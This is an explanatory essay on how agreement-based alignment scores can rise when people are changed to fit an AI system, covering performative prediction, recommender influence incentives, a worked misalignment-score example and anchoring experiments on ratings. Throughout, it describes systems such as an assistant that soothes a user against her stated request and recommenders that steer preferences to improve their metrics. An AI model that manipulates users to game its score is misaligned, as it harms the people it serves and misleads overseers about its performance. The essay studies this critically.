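# Alignment scores based on agreement, and how changing people can raise them

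## What an agreement score measures and how it can be raised

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Researchers and companies often measure it with an agreement score, which shows how closely a system's goals, answers or actions match what people want, say or approve. The score's weakness is that it can rise when people change to match the system, as well as when the system changes to match people.

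*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Eventually Alice routinely eats badly, feels no guilt about it, and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified. If asked to rate the assistant, she sincerely gives it a high mark because she no longer wants what she had asked for.

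### Preferences, beliefs and behaviour

Here, a preference is what a person would choose or rate higher, a belief is what the person thinks is true, and behaviour is what the person does. Behaviour can easily differ from preference. Alice may order a burger while still preferring, on the whole, to eat well. A change in belief can also change a preference, as when the assistant convinces Alice that her blood pressure is fine and she then loses interest in salad.

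*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preferences, which concern what the world ought to be like, from beliefs, which concern what it is like. Much of the literature uses "preference" more loosely, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) acknowledges that researchers also apply the word to beliefs, moods and personality traits. This loose usage matters because many scores record only behaviour, and someone then has to infer the preference behind it. People can choose only among the options they have, and their answers to direct questions vary with the wording.

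A preference shift is a change in a person's preferences over time, whatever its cause. Alice's preferences might have shifted without any assistant, since people tire of diets. Scoring a system that serves a changing person therefore requires a baseline, which is the set of preferences to score it against. Alice's assistant does badly against her wishes on the first day and very well against her wishes on the last day. Another possible baseline is what she would prefer by now if she had never used the assistant, but nobody can observe that directly. If nobody specifies a baseline, the score uses people's preferences at the time of measurement by default.

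### The scores in use

Researchers score a language model against a survey by asking it the survey's questions and comparing the distribution of its answers with that of the human answers. A user-approval score is the share of a system's responses that people like or prefer to an alternative. Developers often train a second model to predict these judgements and use its predictions as the score. Recommenders, which select or rank items such as films or posts for each user, usually get an engagement score, which adds up clicks or minutes of viewing, or an accuracy score, which is the share of clicks that the system predicted correctly. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) measure compatibility of goals in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* by computing the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group, human or artificial, hold conflicting goals. Agreement is one minus that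 probability.

A system can score high on any of these and still be wrong. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people who say they want factual answers still reward, in the moment, the answer that feels right given what they already believe. On factual questions, approval therefore partly measures how much the answer agrees with the user's prior opinions.

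The scores also differ in whether they use people's current judgements or earlier ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that a click comes from users as they are when they click, after everything the recommender has already shown them. A model of approval that developers fit once and then freeze keeps using the judgements people made at the start.

### Four ways for a score to rise

The system may change so that it fits people better. This is what everyone hopes a rising number means.

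An agreement score can also rise because people change to fit the system. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, it cannot distinguish systems that respect people from systems that gain compliance by shaping what people want.

For prediction accuracy there is a neat way to split the two on paper. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, consider a company that replaces an old model φ with a new model θ. Write D(φ) for the data that users generate under the old model, D(θ) for the data they generate under the new one, and Risk for a model's average error on a set of data. The new model's error after release is then

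Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right measures how well the new model predicts users as they were. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improvement in this term learning. The bracket measures how much easier or harder users became to predict once the new model was running, and they call improvement in it steering. Suppose an old recommender mispredicted 30 clicks in 100. Its replacement mispredicts 27 on the old data and 18 after three months of live use. Learning accounts for three points of the gain and steering for the other nine. If a company reports only the fall from 30 to 18, readers can't tell how much came from each.

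The equation is a tautology, as its authors say. Their framework attributes all change in the data to the model's release, but some of those nine points may be natural drift, meaning change in people's preferences that would have happened without the system. A system can also steer people without changing their preferences. When a recommender predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently. Prominent videos get more clicks, so the prediction can come true through placement alone.

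A score can also rise because people stop caring. *The self-unalignment problem* imagines a user who asks an AI assistant for help in being more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art compete with work for the user's attention, so making the user care less about them would probably raise productivity, at least for a while. Caring less can also directly raise some alignment scores. Kierans and colleagues, for example, weight each conflict by how much the parties care about the topic, so a person who stops caring about a topic no longer adds to any conflict over it. Researchers using a survey would detect the change only if they asked how much people care as well as what they want.

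Finally, the score may rise because it counts different people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a media outlet whose inflammatory content appeals to readers with extreme views and alienates moderate ones. If the readers who stay are easier to predict, accuracy rises even though no individual has changed. The people who remain also may not represent everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

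Pooling ratings has a similar effect without anyone leaving. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns that when developers merge yes-or-no approval ratings into one signal, the majority's preferences can drown out those of people who dislike, for instance, chatbots that simulate a human being. If a score also counts AI agents, adding many that share the majority's goal raises agreement without affecting any person.

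### Whether anything selects for the shift

Preference shifts that raise a score can call for different responses. In the mildest case, people's preferences shift, nothing rewards the shift, and the only problem is that the score is misleading.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives an example from a mathematical model. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of the user's values, updates it at rate λ, and pulls the user towards it with strength α. The user also learns, at rate w, from social surroundings that change at a steady speed v. In the long run, the gap between the user's values and the assistant's estimate settles at v/λ, whatever the strength of the pull. A stronger pull does leave the user further behind the surroundings, at a distance that settles at v(α + λ)/(λw). With the paper's default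 rates (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), a user under no pull trails the surroundings by 20v, and a user under a pull of 0.5 trails by 120v. The gap between user and assistant is 10v in both cases, so an agreement score based on it would be the same for both assistants. This is algebra on assumed behaviour, with no data from real users, but it shows that a score can completely miss an influence it wasn't designed to detect.

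Training a system on the score makes the problem worse. A system has an influence incentive whenever it would score higher by changing people than by leaving them as they are. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training for long-term results directly creates this incentive, because making people's preferences easier to satisfy improves results at every later step.

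Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system does it. A recommender that learns only from the next click may have an incentive that is present but not revealed, because its training never includes the later effects of its choices.

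Hidden incentives can reappear when someone outside the system selects learners by score. Krueger and colleagues tested a method that trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. In their simulated news service, recommenders selected this way made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further than recommenders that weren't. They designed the simulation so that interests could drift, so the result shows the effect of selection but doesn't show how easily real readers' interests change.

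A company does something structurally similar when it runs rival versions of a feed for months and keeps the one with the most engagement, as does a market in which the most engaging product survives. This comparison is an inference, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, notes that firms with enough power over their users can steer whole populations towards more profitable outcomes. Where such selection happens, fixing the training objective will not be enough, because managers or the market will still select for engagement.

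### Russell's argument

The idea reached a wide audience through *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell considers social media algorithms designed to maximise the number of clicks on the items they show. The obvious way to do this is to show people what they already like, but Russell argues that an algorithm can also change what people like, because the user's mind is part of the environment it acts on. Over time, the algorithm does best by making users more predictable, since it can then more easily choose items they will click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and blames such algorithms for a resurgence of fascism. In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, and lists as an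 open problem how to ensure that AI systems gain nothing by making human preferences easier to satisfy.

A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted the logic for a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubted that it described any existing one. The post argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from doing so would be negligible compared with the noise and the much larger gains from serving people's existing tastes. It also objected that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel gives them information rather than changing what they want. One reply pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with using deep reinforcement learning, a method that can credit an action with its later rewards, for its notifications. This shows a possible incentive to change users' preferences,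 but not that any preferences changed.

The objection seems right about where the burden of proof lies. Russell's argument shows what a far-sighted maximiser of clicks would do, but experiments are needed to tell whether real recommenders are far-sighted and real users easily influenced. The objection has less force against selection by score, which needs no foresight in the algorithm. Later work has mostly studied the incentive itself. Krueger and colleagues tested for it in simple learners, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that designers estimate the shifts a recommender would cause before deciding to release it, and formal models of changing preferences appeared from 2024.

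### Why a ban on influence is no answer

Some influence on people's preferences is good, so forbidding AI systems to change people at all would be too broad a remedy. Teachers change what their pupils care about, therapists change what their patients want, and a good argument may do either. Schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, and public health services try to make people want cigarettes less. Kanwal and Tran, who give these examples, call preventing all AI influence on preferences "an implausible goal". Even a survey that checks whether a system has changed its users' preferences will change them a little. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the odds were the same.

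A ban would also block changes that people want. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he or she feels left out of a whole cuisine. A recommender required to preserve current tastes would keep that person away from mushrooms for good. This is lock-in, which means holding people to earlier preferences even after they would have changed their minds. It would be just as objectionable if an assistant kept enforcing Alice's first request for years after her doctor had told her the diet was doing harm.

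Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of building systems that have no incentive to change people. They generally prefer this to giving systems an incentive to keep people as they are, because it leaves room for preferences to change through good arguments and evidence. But a system with no incentive to change its users may still change them by accident, and its agreement score can rise when it does.

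## A misalignment score applied to a shop's recommender

Kierans and colleagues' goal-compatibility score is simple enough to work out by hand, and one of their published examples is a shop's recommender. A reader can therefore change one goal at a time and see how the score changes. They published the final version of their paper in April 2025, in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, a large annual AI meeting.

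Kierans and colleagues wanted to replace a yes-or-no verdict on whether an AI system is aligned with a number that depends on whose goals are at stake and on what issue. Kierans explained why in an article for general readers, published in Stuff (2025). If an accident seems likely, a pedestrian might want a self-driving car to brake hard while the passenger would prefer it to swerve, so the car cannot fully suit both.

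### From controversy to misalignment

The score adapts an older measure of public controversy. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) defined the "contention" of a topic as the probability that two people picked at random from a population hold conflicting stances on it. They calculated it from polls, votes and tweets, and treated American adults and American scientists as separate populations because a topic can divide one group but hardly divide the other. Kierans and colleagues, including Dori-Hacohen, replaced stances with goals and added AI systems to the population.

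In the model, an agent is any member of the group, whether a person, an AI system or a company. A problem area is a set of related matters, such as grocery shopping. Each agent holds at most one goal in each area. Every pair of goals has a conflict value c, which is 0 if the goals are fully compatible and 1 if achieving one rules out the other. Each agent gives each area an importance weight w between 0 and 1.

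For a group of n agents, the misalignment in one problem area is

misalignment = Σ c(gᵢ, gⱼ) × √(wᵢ × wⱼ) / (n(n − 1))

The sum counts each pair of different agents in both orders, for a total of n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The formula gives the average conflict between two agents, scaled by how much they care. The overall score is the plain average across problem areas. If every weight is 1 and every conflict is 0 or 1, the formula gives the chance that two randomly drawn agents have conflicting goals. Otherwise, it is better read as the average severity of conflict.

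The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights. Kierans and colleagues chose it partly because it shrinks a conflict when one agent cares a lot and the other cares little, and reduces it to zero if either doesn't care at all. In the standard version, an agent with no goal in an area also conflicts with nobody over it.

There is a simpler formula for goals that exclude each other, with all weights at 1. Write n₁ for the number of agents with the first goal, n₂ for the number with the second, and so on:

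misalignment = Σ 2 × nₐ × n_b / (n(n − 1))

Here the sum includes each pair of different goals once. If three friends want pizza and two want curry, misalignment is 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4), or 0.6. In a large group with two goals, the maximum score is about 0.5, which occurs when the group splits evenly. With four goals, the maximum is about 0.75. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that a group is as divided as two goals allow.

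### The shopping case

The example has three agents: a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's recommender. In the food area, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants to increase net profits, and the recommender aims to maximise the value of each checkout. The customer orders groceries through an app, and the recommender saves time by suggesting familiar items and combinations for meals. The three goals fit together fairly well, so Kierans and colleagues set every conflict at 0.1. The weights are 0.8 for the customer, 0.9 for the retailer and 1 for the recommender.

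When the same customer shops for household goods late at night, the recommender leads them to buy holiday items on clearance that they don't need. The customer feels guilty and returns the items for a refund. The customer's goal here is to avoid impulse buying (weight 0.6), the retailer's is to move inventory (0.7), and the recommender's is still to maximise checkout value (1). The table shows each pair's conflict value multiplied by the geometric mean of the pair's weights.

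| Pair | Food | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × 0.849 = 0.085 | 0.5 × 0.648 = 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × 0.894 = 0.089 | 0.9 × 0.775 = 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × 0.949 = 0.095 | 0.3 × 0.837 = 0.251 |
| Average of the three pairs | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The unrounded scores for the two areas average 0.26. Kierans and colleagues, who published these scores, note that they match the intuition that the three agents are much better aligned on groceries than on household goods. But they chose the weights and conflict values themselves to illustrate the model, so the match shows that the arithmetic gives sensible results but is not evidence about real shoppers.

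They also assigned the customer's goal directly. A real shop would probably have to infer it from purchases, and the late-night order would then count as evidence that the customer wanted the goods. The measured conflict would fall even though the customer still wanted to avoid impulse buying. The refund might correct the inference if the shop included refunds in its data.

### Moving the customer instead of the recommender

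In the published example, everyone's goals stay fixed. The figures below come from putting changed goals into the paper's formula for household goods, and do not appear in the paper itself. Agents keep their original weights in every row but the last. An agent that adopts another's goal also takes on that goal's conflicts with everyone else.

| Change | Misalignment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.58 |
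| The recommender adopts the customer's goal | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The customer adopts the recommender's goal | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| The customer's weight falls to zero | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Redesigning the recommender to help the customer avoid impulse buying is what most people would call alignment, but it improves the score less than getting the customer to want bigger checkouts. The score improves most when the customer no longer cares. Making the customer partly indifferent, by halving their weight to 0.3, also lowers misalignment, to 0.32.

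The difference between 0.25 and 0.15 comes entirely from the retailer, whose conflict is 0.5 with the customer's goal and 0.3 with the recommender's. Once the customer and the recommender share a goal, all the remaining misalignment is between them and the retailer. It equals the retailer's conflict with the shared goal multiplied by (0.648 + 0.837) / 3, or about 0.495.

With only the customer and the recommender in the group, misalignment starts at 0.70 and falls to zero if either one changes to match the other. The formula treats conflict as symmetric, so it has no term for which one changed. Kanwal and Tran find the same flaw in alignment defined as satisfying expressed preferences.

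The misalignment score falls most when the group converges on whichever goal conflicts less with the goals of its other members. In a group made up of a company, its software and one customer, that will often be the commercial goal. The formula does not inherently favor persuading people. If the retailer's two conflict values were swapped, changing the recommender's goal would give a score of 0.15, while changing the customer's would give 0.25.

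Misalignment can also rise when the retailer takes the customer's side. Suppose the retailer gives up on moving inventory and adopts the goal of avoiding impulse buying, while the recommender carries on as before. Misalignment rises from 0.42 to 0.48 because the retailer, though now in agreement with the customer, is in sharp conflict with the recommender. A company that judged its policies by this score alone would conclude that this first step towards its customer had made things worse.

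The calculation shows only that a recommender would have an incentive to influence shoppers if someone rewarded a lower score. It doesn't show that a real recommender would persuade anyone. In the example, no one trains a system on the score or uses it to select one, and a retailer can rewrite a recommender's objective far more easily than it can change a shopper's mind.

### Changing who is in the group

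The score can fall a long way without anybody's goal changing. If a group has 60 people who share one goal and 40 AI agents with an incompatible goal, all with weights of 1, misalignment is 2 × 60 × 40 / (100 × 99), or about 0.48. Adding 300 more copies of the AI makes it 2 × 60 × 340 / (400 × 399), or about 0.26, because most random pairs now consist of two identical AI agents, which agree.

The first 20 copies make the sides equal and raise the score slightly, to 0.50. Further copies lower it.

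Giving 25 of the original 40 AI agents the people's goal would also produce a score of 0.26, as would persuading 45 of the 60 people to adopt the AI's goal. An obvious fix is to count only pairs of one person and one AI agent, as in the right-hand column below.

| Change | All pairs | Person–AI pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Give 25 AI agents the people's goal | 0.26 | 0.38 |
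| Persuade 45 people to adopt the AI's goal | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Add 300 copies of the AI | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The repair deals with the copies completely. It does nothing about persuasion, which still gets a better score than reprogramming.

Adding people can also hide a conflict. Kierans and colleagues remark that it is easy to add agents of any type to the shopping example and recalculate. With 100 identical customers, one retailer and one recommender, misalignment on household goods drops from 0.42 to 0.02. The recommender now leads 100 people into purchases they regret, yet the score is nearly perfect because almost every random pair consists of two customers who agree. Counting only customer–recommender pairs would give 0.70 for any number of customers.

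The effect also appears in the paper's other case study, a simulated street with 1,000 agents, made up of pedestrians and self-driving cars. Both types want to avoid collisions and traffic violations, but Kierans and colleagues assume that they may conflict over how to do so. They vary the share of cars and find that misalignment peaks when the two types are equally numerous. With the paper's weights and total conflict, the formula gives about 0.11 at an even split and about 0.04 when nine agents in ten are cars, even though the street is no safer for the remaining pedestrians.

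Averaging across problem areas lowers this score further. The street example has eight areas, and pedestrians give a high weight to only one of them, being hit by a car (0.99). That area alone scores about 0.35 at an even split. The other seven, such as keeping to an appropriate speed, have low weights for pedestrians and bring the average down to 0.11. Whoever chooses the areas therefore has a lot of control over the score, and the paper describes defining them rigorously as an unsolved problem.

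Kierans and colleagues discuss whether every agent should have the same chance of being drawn. They write that future researchers could change this or scale up parts of the population, but advise against it because the model's practical value lies in aligning AI more fairly. That defence is reasonable for people, since it works like one person, one vote, but it is much weaker for software. A company can run one recommender for a million shoppers or a million copies with one shopper each, and the shoppers' experience may be identical while the score differs enormously.

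### What the authors can say in reply

Kierans and colleagues present the score as a description of a group at one moment, and they never promised that it would resist influence. Such a description can be accurate however the situation came about. If a customer really has come to want what the recommender offers, the two do conflict less. On this reading, the score is correct in the shopping case, but it would be a mistake to take a fall in misalignment as proof that the recommender had improved.

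This is a fair defence of the measure in its earlier use, the study of controversy. Someone who studies controversy wants to know how divided a population is and need not care which side gained. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues plotted contention over time for three topics, including the death penalty. If 70% of people favour a policy and 30% oppose it, contention is 0.42, and a measure of division should give the same value if the proportions are reversed. But the word "alignment" usually also implies that the system should do the adapting, which the formula does not represent.

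Researchers can also repeat the measurement. A series of scores would show that misalignment on household goods fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but not why. If the researchers also record the score's inputs, which are every agent's goal and weight, at each date, they can see that the recommender's goal stayed the same and the customer's changed. Publishing those records with the score would take little work and would expose most of the cases above, including the copies.

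Such records still don't establish the cause. The customer may have wanted more household goods because they had moved into an empty house, which would be natural drift. Separating this from the recommender's influence requires a suitable baseline. The model also leaves out power relations between agents, as the paper notes. These matter a good deal in the shop, because the recommender chooses what the customer sees and the customer has no comparable control over the recommender.

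The case studies only calculate scores, so one could also reply that nobody has proposed training a system to minimise this number. The paper's suggestions for future use come closer to doing so. Kierans and colleagues say their model could help design training methods that balance the preferences of several groups, and could let policymakers require new frontier models to reach certain alignment scores. In Stuff, Kierans likewise recommends such frameworks for measuring systems already in use and for setting standards. A company that must pass a threshold has a reason to lower the score by any means the rules allow, even if it never trains a system on that score.

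The score would depend heavily on whether the regulator surveyed people before a model's release or after a year of contact with it. The proposal for required scores mentions "some set of problem areas and preference data" but doesn't specify when the data should be collected.

The most interesting reply is to count goals about persuasion itself. Under Kierans and colleagues' standard rule, an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody. They recognise that this rule may fail when another agent intends to give that agent a goal. They suggest allowing conflict in such cases and adding goals about which goals people should hold, such as "Mind my own business". Customers could then object to being changed, whatever their views on household goods.

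To test this, we can add a third problem area to the shopping case: whether the recommender may change the customer's tastes. Suppose the customer wants them left alone, and the recommender's goal is to change them whenever that raises sales. Their conflict and both weights are set at 1, and the retailer has no goal in this area. Overall misalignment is 0.28. If the recommender succeeds and the customer adopts its goal for household goods, the figure falls to 0.19. The new area adds the same amount before and after, because it records only the disagreement about persuasion, not whether any took place. If the customer also comes to accept being persuaded, misalignment falls further to 0.08.

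The added area still has some value because it records the customer's objection for as long as the customer holds it, and a large enough weight on it would stop the overall score from looking good. But using it requires someone to know the recommender's goals, and Kierans admits in Stuff that learning the goals of AI agents is much harder than surveying people. A recommender built only to raise checkout value might change its customers as a side effect, without any goal that an analyst would label persuasion. The added area would then show no conflict.

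## Film and product ratings that follow the prediction shown

The shopping example used an invented customer to show how a score could improve if the customer took on the recommender's goal. Film ratings are a simple case with real people. A recommender predicts how many stars a user will give a film and shows the user the prediction. The user watches the film and rates it, and the recommender's accuracy score depends on how close the prediction was to that rating. If seeing the prediction pulls the user's rating towards it, the score improves even though the recommender hasn't changed.

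Psychologists call this pull anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The number on the wheel influenced the answers, although everyone could see that it was random. It wasn't obvious that anchoring would also affect film ratings, because they are opinions and, unlike those quantities, have no correct value.

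### The laboratory experiments

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films. People who saw no prediction for a film gave it much the same rating as the first time. In other cases, they saw a "predicted" rating that was really their own earlier rating moved up or down by one point, and they tended to rate higher or lower to match. They did so whether or not the prediction was accurate, though they could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

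These people were rating films from memory, and anyone with a faded memory of a film might rely on a number. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, therefore tested people who had just watched something for the first time. They had described the same three experiments in detail in a 2011 workshop volume, the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings*.

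In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five stars. A control group of 29 saw no prediction. The rest saw an invented prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars, either before or after the episode. The researchers told some participants that the recommender was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

The second experiment used a working recommender to choose an unseen television programme for each of 197 people. Each person saw the recommender's real prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes. Forty of the jokes came with a prediction, and the researchers moved 30 of those predictions up or down by 0.5 to 1.5 stars.

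The last column of the table shows the difference between the two average ratings divided by three, the number of stars between the high and low displays. In the last two rows, the averages are relative to the recommender's real prediction.

| Experiment | Average after high display | Average after low display | Pull per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, prediction shown before | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.23 |
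| Sitcom, prediction shown after | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, "tentative" prediction shown before | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.08 |
| Television programmes | +0.40 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | +0.53 | −0.53 | 0.35 |

For jokes, ratings moved roughly in proportion to the change made to the prediction. The published estimate is 0.35 stars for every star added or subtracted.

Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the pull of a displayed prediction depends on how reliable people think the recommender is. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the pull itself. The difference in ratings between people shown high predictions and people shown low ones shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars when the prediction was called "tentative", but with about 30 people in each group, a change of that size could well be chance.

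A later experiment partly supports them. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played 30 people ten-second excerpts of songs, having already learned how much each person liked them. Before each excerpt, the listener received a recommender's prediction that they would like or dislike it. A "dislike" prediction lowered ratings of songs people liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and a "like" prediction raised ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. The predictions came from three recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and listeners soon trusted the most accurate one most. Its "dislike" predictions lowered ratings of liked songs by about a quarter of a point more than the least accurate recommender's did, but trust made no detectable difference to the effect of "like" predictions.

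### How much of the error disappears

Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars if left alone, and the recommender displays a prediction of 4. With the pull from the joke experiment, the user moves 35% of the way towards the display:

reported rating = 3 + 0.35 × (4 − 3) = 3.35

The recommender was wrong by a full star, but its measured error is 0.65. If the company squares its errors, as is common, the measured error falls from 1 to 0.42, a drop of more than half, although the prediction is no better. With the smaller pull of 0.17 found for television programmes, the measured error is 0.83 before squaring. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, all of this improvement comes from steering and none from learning.

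When people revise an estimate after seeing advice, researchers call the fraction of the gap they close the "weight of advice". *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, cites an average of about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system's help. A doctor may be right to move towards a good estimate of a medical fact, but a viewer has no comparable reason to move an opinion of a sitcom towards a predicted rating.

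The worked example assumes that people move a fixed share of the way from their own opinion to the prediction shown. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. If the assumption were right, showing unaltered predictions for jokes should have cut the typical error by about a third. The root-mean-square error, a standard measure of typical error, was about 1.07 stars when people saw no prediction and 0.99 when they saw the real one. For television programmes, it was 0.95 without a prediction and 0.97 with one. The groups were small or not perfectly matched, so the check is imprecise, but showing real predictions seems to shrink a recommender's scattered errors much less than the example implies.

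The reduction in measured error is clearer when all the errors go in one direction. When the researchers raised predictions for jokes by 1.5 stars, the predictions shown exceeded users' ratings by only about 1 star on average. If a recommender inflated every joke's prediction this way, comparing its predictions with users' ratings would miss about a third of the inflation.

Anchored ratings can also make a better recommender look worse. Suppose engineers test a new model on ratings that users gave after seeing the old model's predictions. For the film above, the new model predicts 2.3, which is 0.7 stars from the user's real opinion, while the old model's prediction was off by one star. But measured against the recorded rating of 3.35, the new model is off by 1.05 stars and the old one by 0.65.

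The researchers chose which predictions to display, so these experiments did not reward any system for pulling ratings toward its predictions. In the simple model, a recommender scored on accuracy would still do best by displaying the user's true opinion, because the pull removes only part of any error. Its owners could raise its score by making predictions prominent and authoritative, but not by falsifying them. A recommender scored on average rating would have an influence incentive to overpraise everything, because displaying 5 stars instead of 4 would raise the reported rating from 3.35 to 3.7.

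Retraining on anchored ratings would slow the correction of an error but not prevent it. If the next prediction for similar users were 3.35, they would report about 3.12, and the following round of users, shown 3.12, would report about 3.04. This assumes each round of users starts with the same opinion. Adomavicius and colleagues left open how far the same people would move if a recommender kept giving them biased predictions.

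### Taste or only the reported number

Some evidence suggests that the prediction shown mainly affects the rating people give, rather than their experience of what they are rating. In the sitcom experiment, a prediction shown after the episode had about as much effect as one shown before it, and a prediction seen afterwards cannot have changed how people experienced the programme. *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* therefore places the effect at the point when viewers form their answer. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference in effect between the two timings.

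In randomised experiments, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that showing predictions graphically distorted users' ratings less than showing them as numbers, although no design removed the distortion. Part of the cause was that the predictions and ratings shared a scale, which made it easy for users to reuse the number shown. A real change in taste shouldn't depend much on whether the prediction was shown graphically or as a number.

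But copying numbers can't be the whole explanation, since Cheung and colleagues got the effect with the words "like" and "dislike". They interpret their result as a direct change in how people value the music. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk at a Dutch management research institute, describes studies in which displayed recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay. People may take more care over a price than over a star rating. Still, someone could pay more because they believe the recommender picks good products, even if their tastes haven't changed.

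A lasting preference shift should show up later and in other choices. Someone who has really come to like a sitcom more should be more eager to watch a second episode, and should still rate the first one higher a month later without seeing a prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues asked for ratings immediately after viewing, so their results show that people's reported ratings changed, but not whether the change lasted.

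### The MovieLens field experiment

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment on MovieLens, a free, non-commercial website that recommends films but does not show them. To find out why people watch what a recommender suggests, the experiment separated the effect of reminding them that a film exists from the effect of telling them that they will probably like it.

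For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings. They grouped the films in threes with nearly equal predictions and randomly put one from each group into each of three sets:

- Films in the control set appeared neither in the site's "top picks" nor in the researchers' surveys.
- Films in the exposure-only set could appear in a survey, which showed the title and poster, and asked users what rating they expected to give and how certain they were.
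- Films in the recommended set could appear in the survey and also among the top picks, with a predicted rating.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months. In the researchers' preferred comparison, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added another 1.8. Recommendation also made users more likely to open a film's details page. If a recommender were scored on whether people watch the films it suggests, its own suggestions would therefore raise its score.

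The survey hid the predicted rating, so users could not copy it. On average, recommending a film did not bring users' expected ratings closer to the site's prediction. It did among users who had been most uncertain about the film, but by only about 0.05 stars. This may understate the effect, because users convinced by a recommendation could watch the film and so drop out of the comparison.

These shifts are in what people believe about films they haven't seen, not in their tastes. The laboratory studies measured ratings after viewing, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable. The latest version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), also finds that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

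### Ratings collected before the display

*Leave No User Behind* (2021) describes two ways to deal with anchored ratings: adjust them afterwards, or design the interface to prevent the bias. The adjustment is easy if the pull is known. In the example above, (3.35 − 0.35 × 4) / 0.65 recovers the true rating of 3. But the pull varies between people. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the manipulation and a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. If this user's pull were 0.1 instead of 0.35, they would report 3.1, and the same adjustment would give 2.6, which is further from 3 than the unadjusted rating.

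Hiding the prediction on the rating form is a more reliable remedy, but not a complete one if users saw the number when they chose the film. To measure accuracy without this influence, a platform needs to pick some films at random, never show users a prediction for them, and compare its accuracy on those films with its accuracy on the rest. Good records also help. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists anchoring as a possible bias in MovieLens ratings and notes that the site records when a user enters a rating, not when they watched the film. Without the viewing time, the recommender's own effects are harder to detect.

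Platforms can also ask users what they expect before showing them anything. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) provides a procedure for doing so and more than a year of answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used these data to compare people's forecasts with the recommender's in 551 cases where a member forecast a rating for an unseen film and then rated it at least a day later. The members' forecasts correlated with their later ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the MovieLens predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained.

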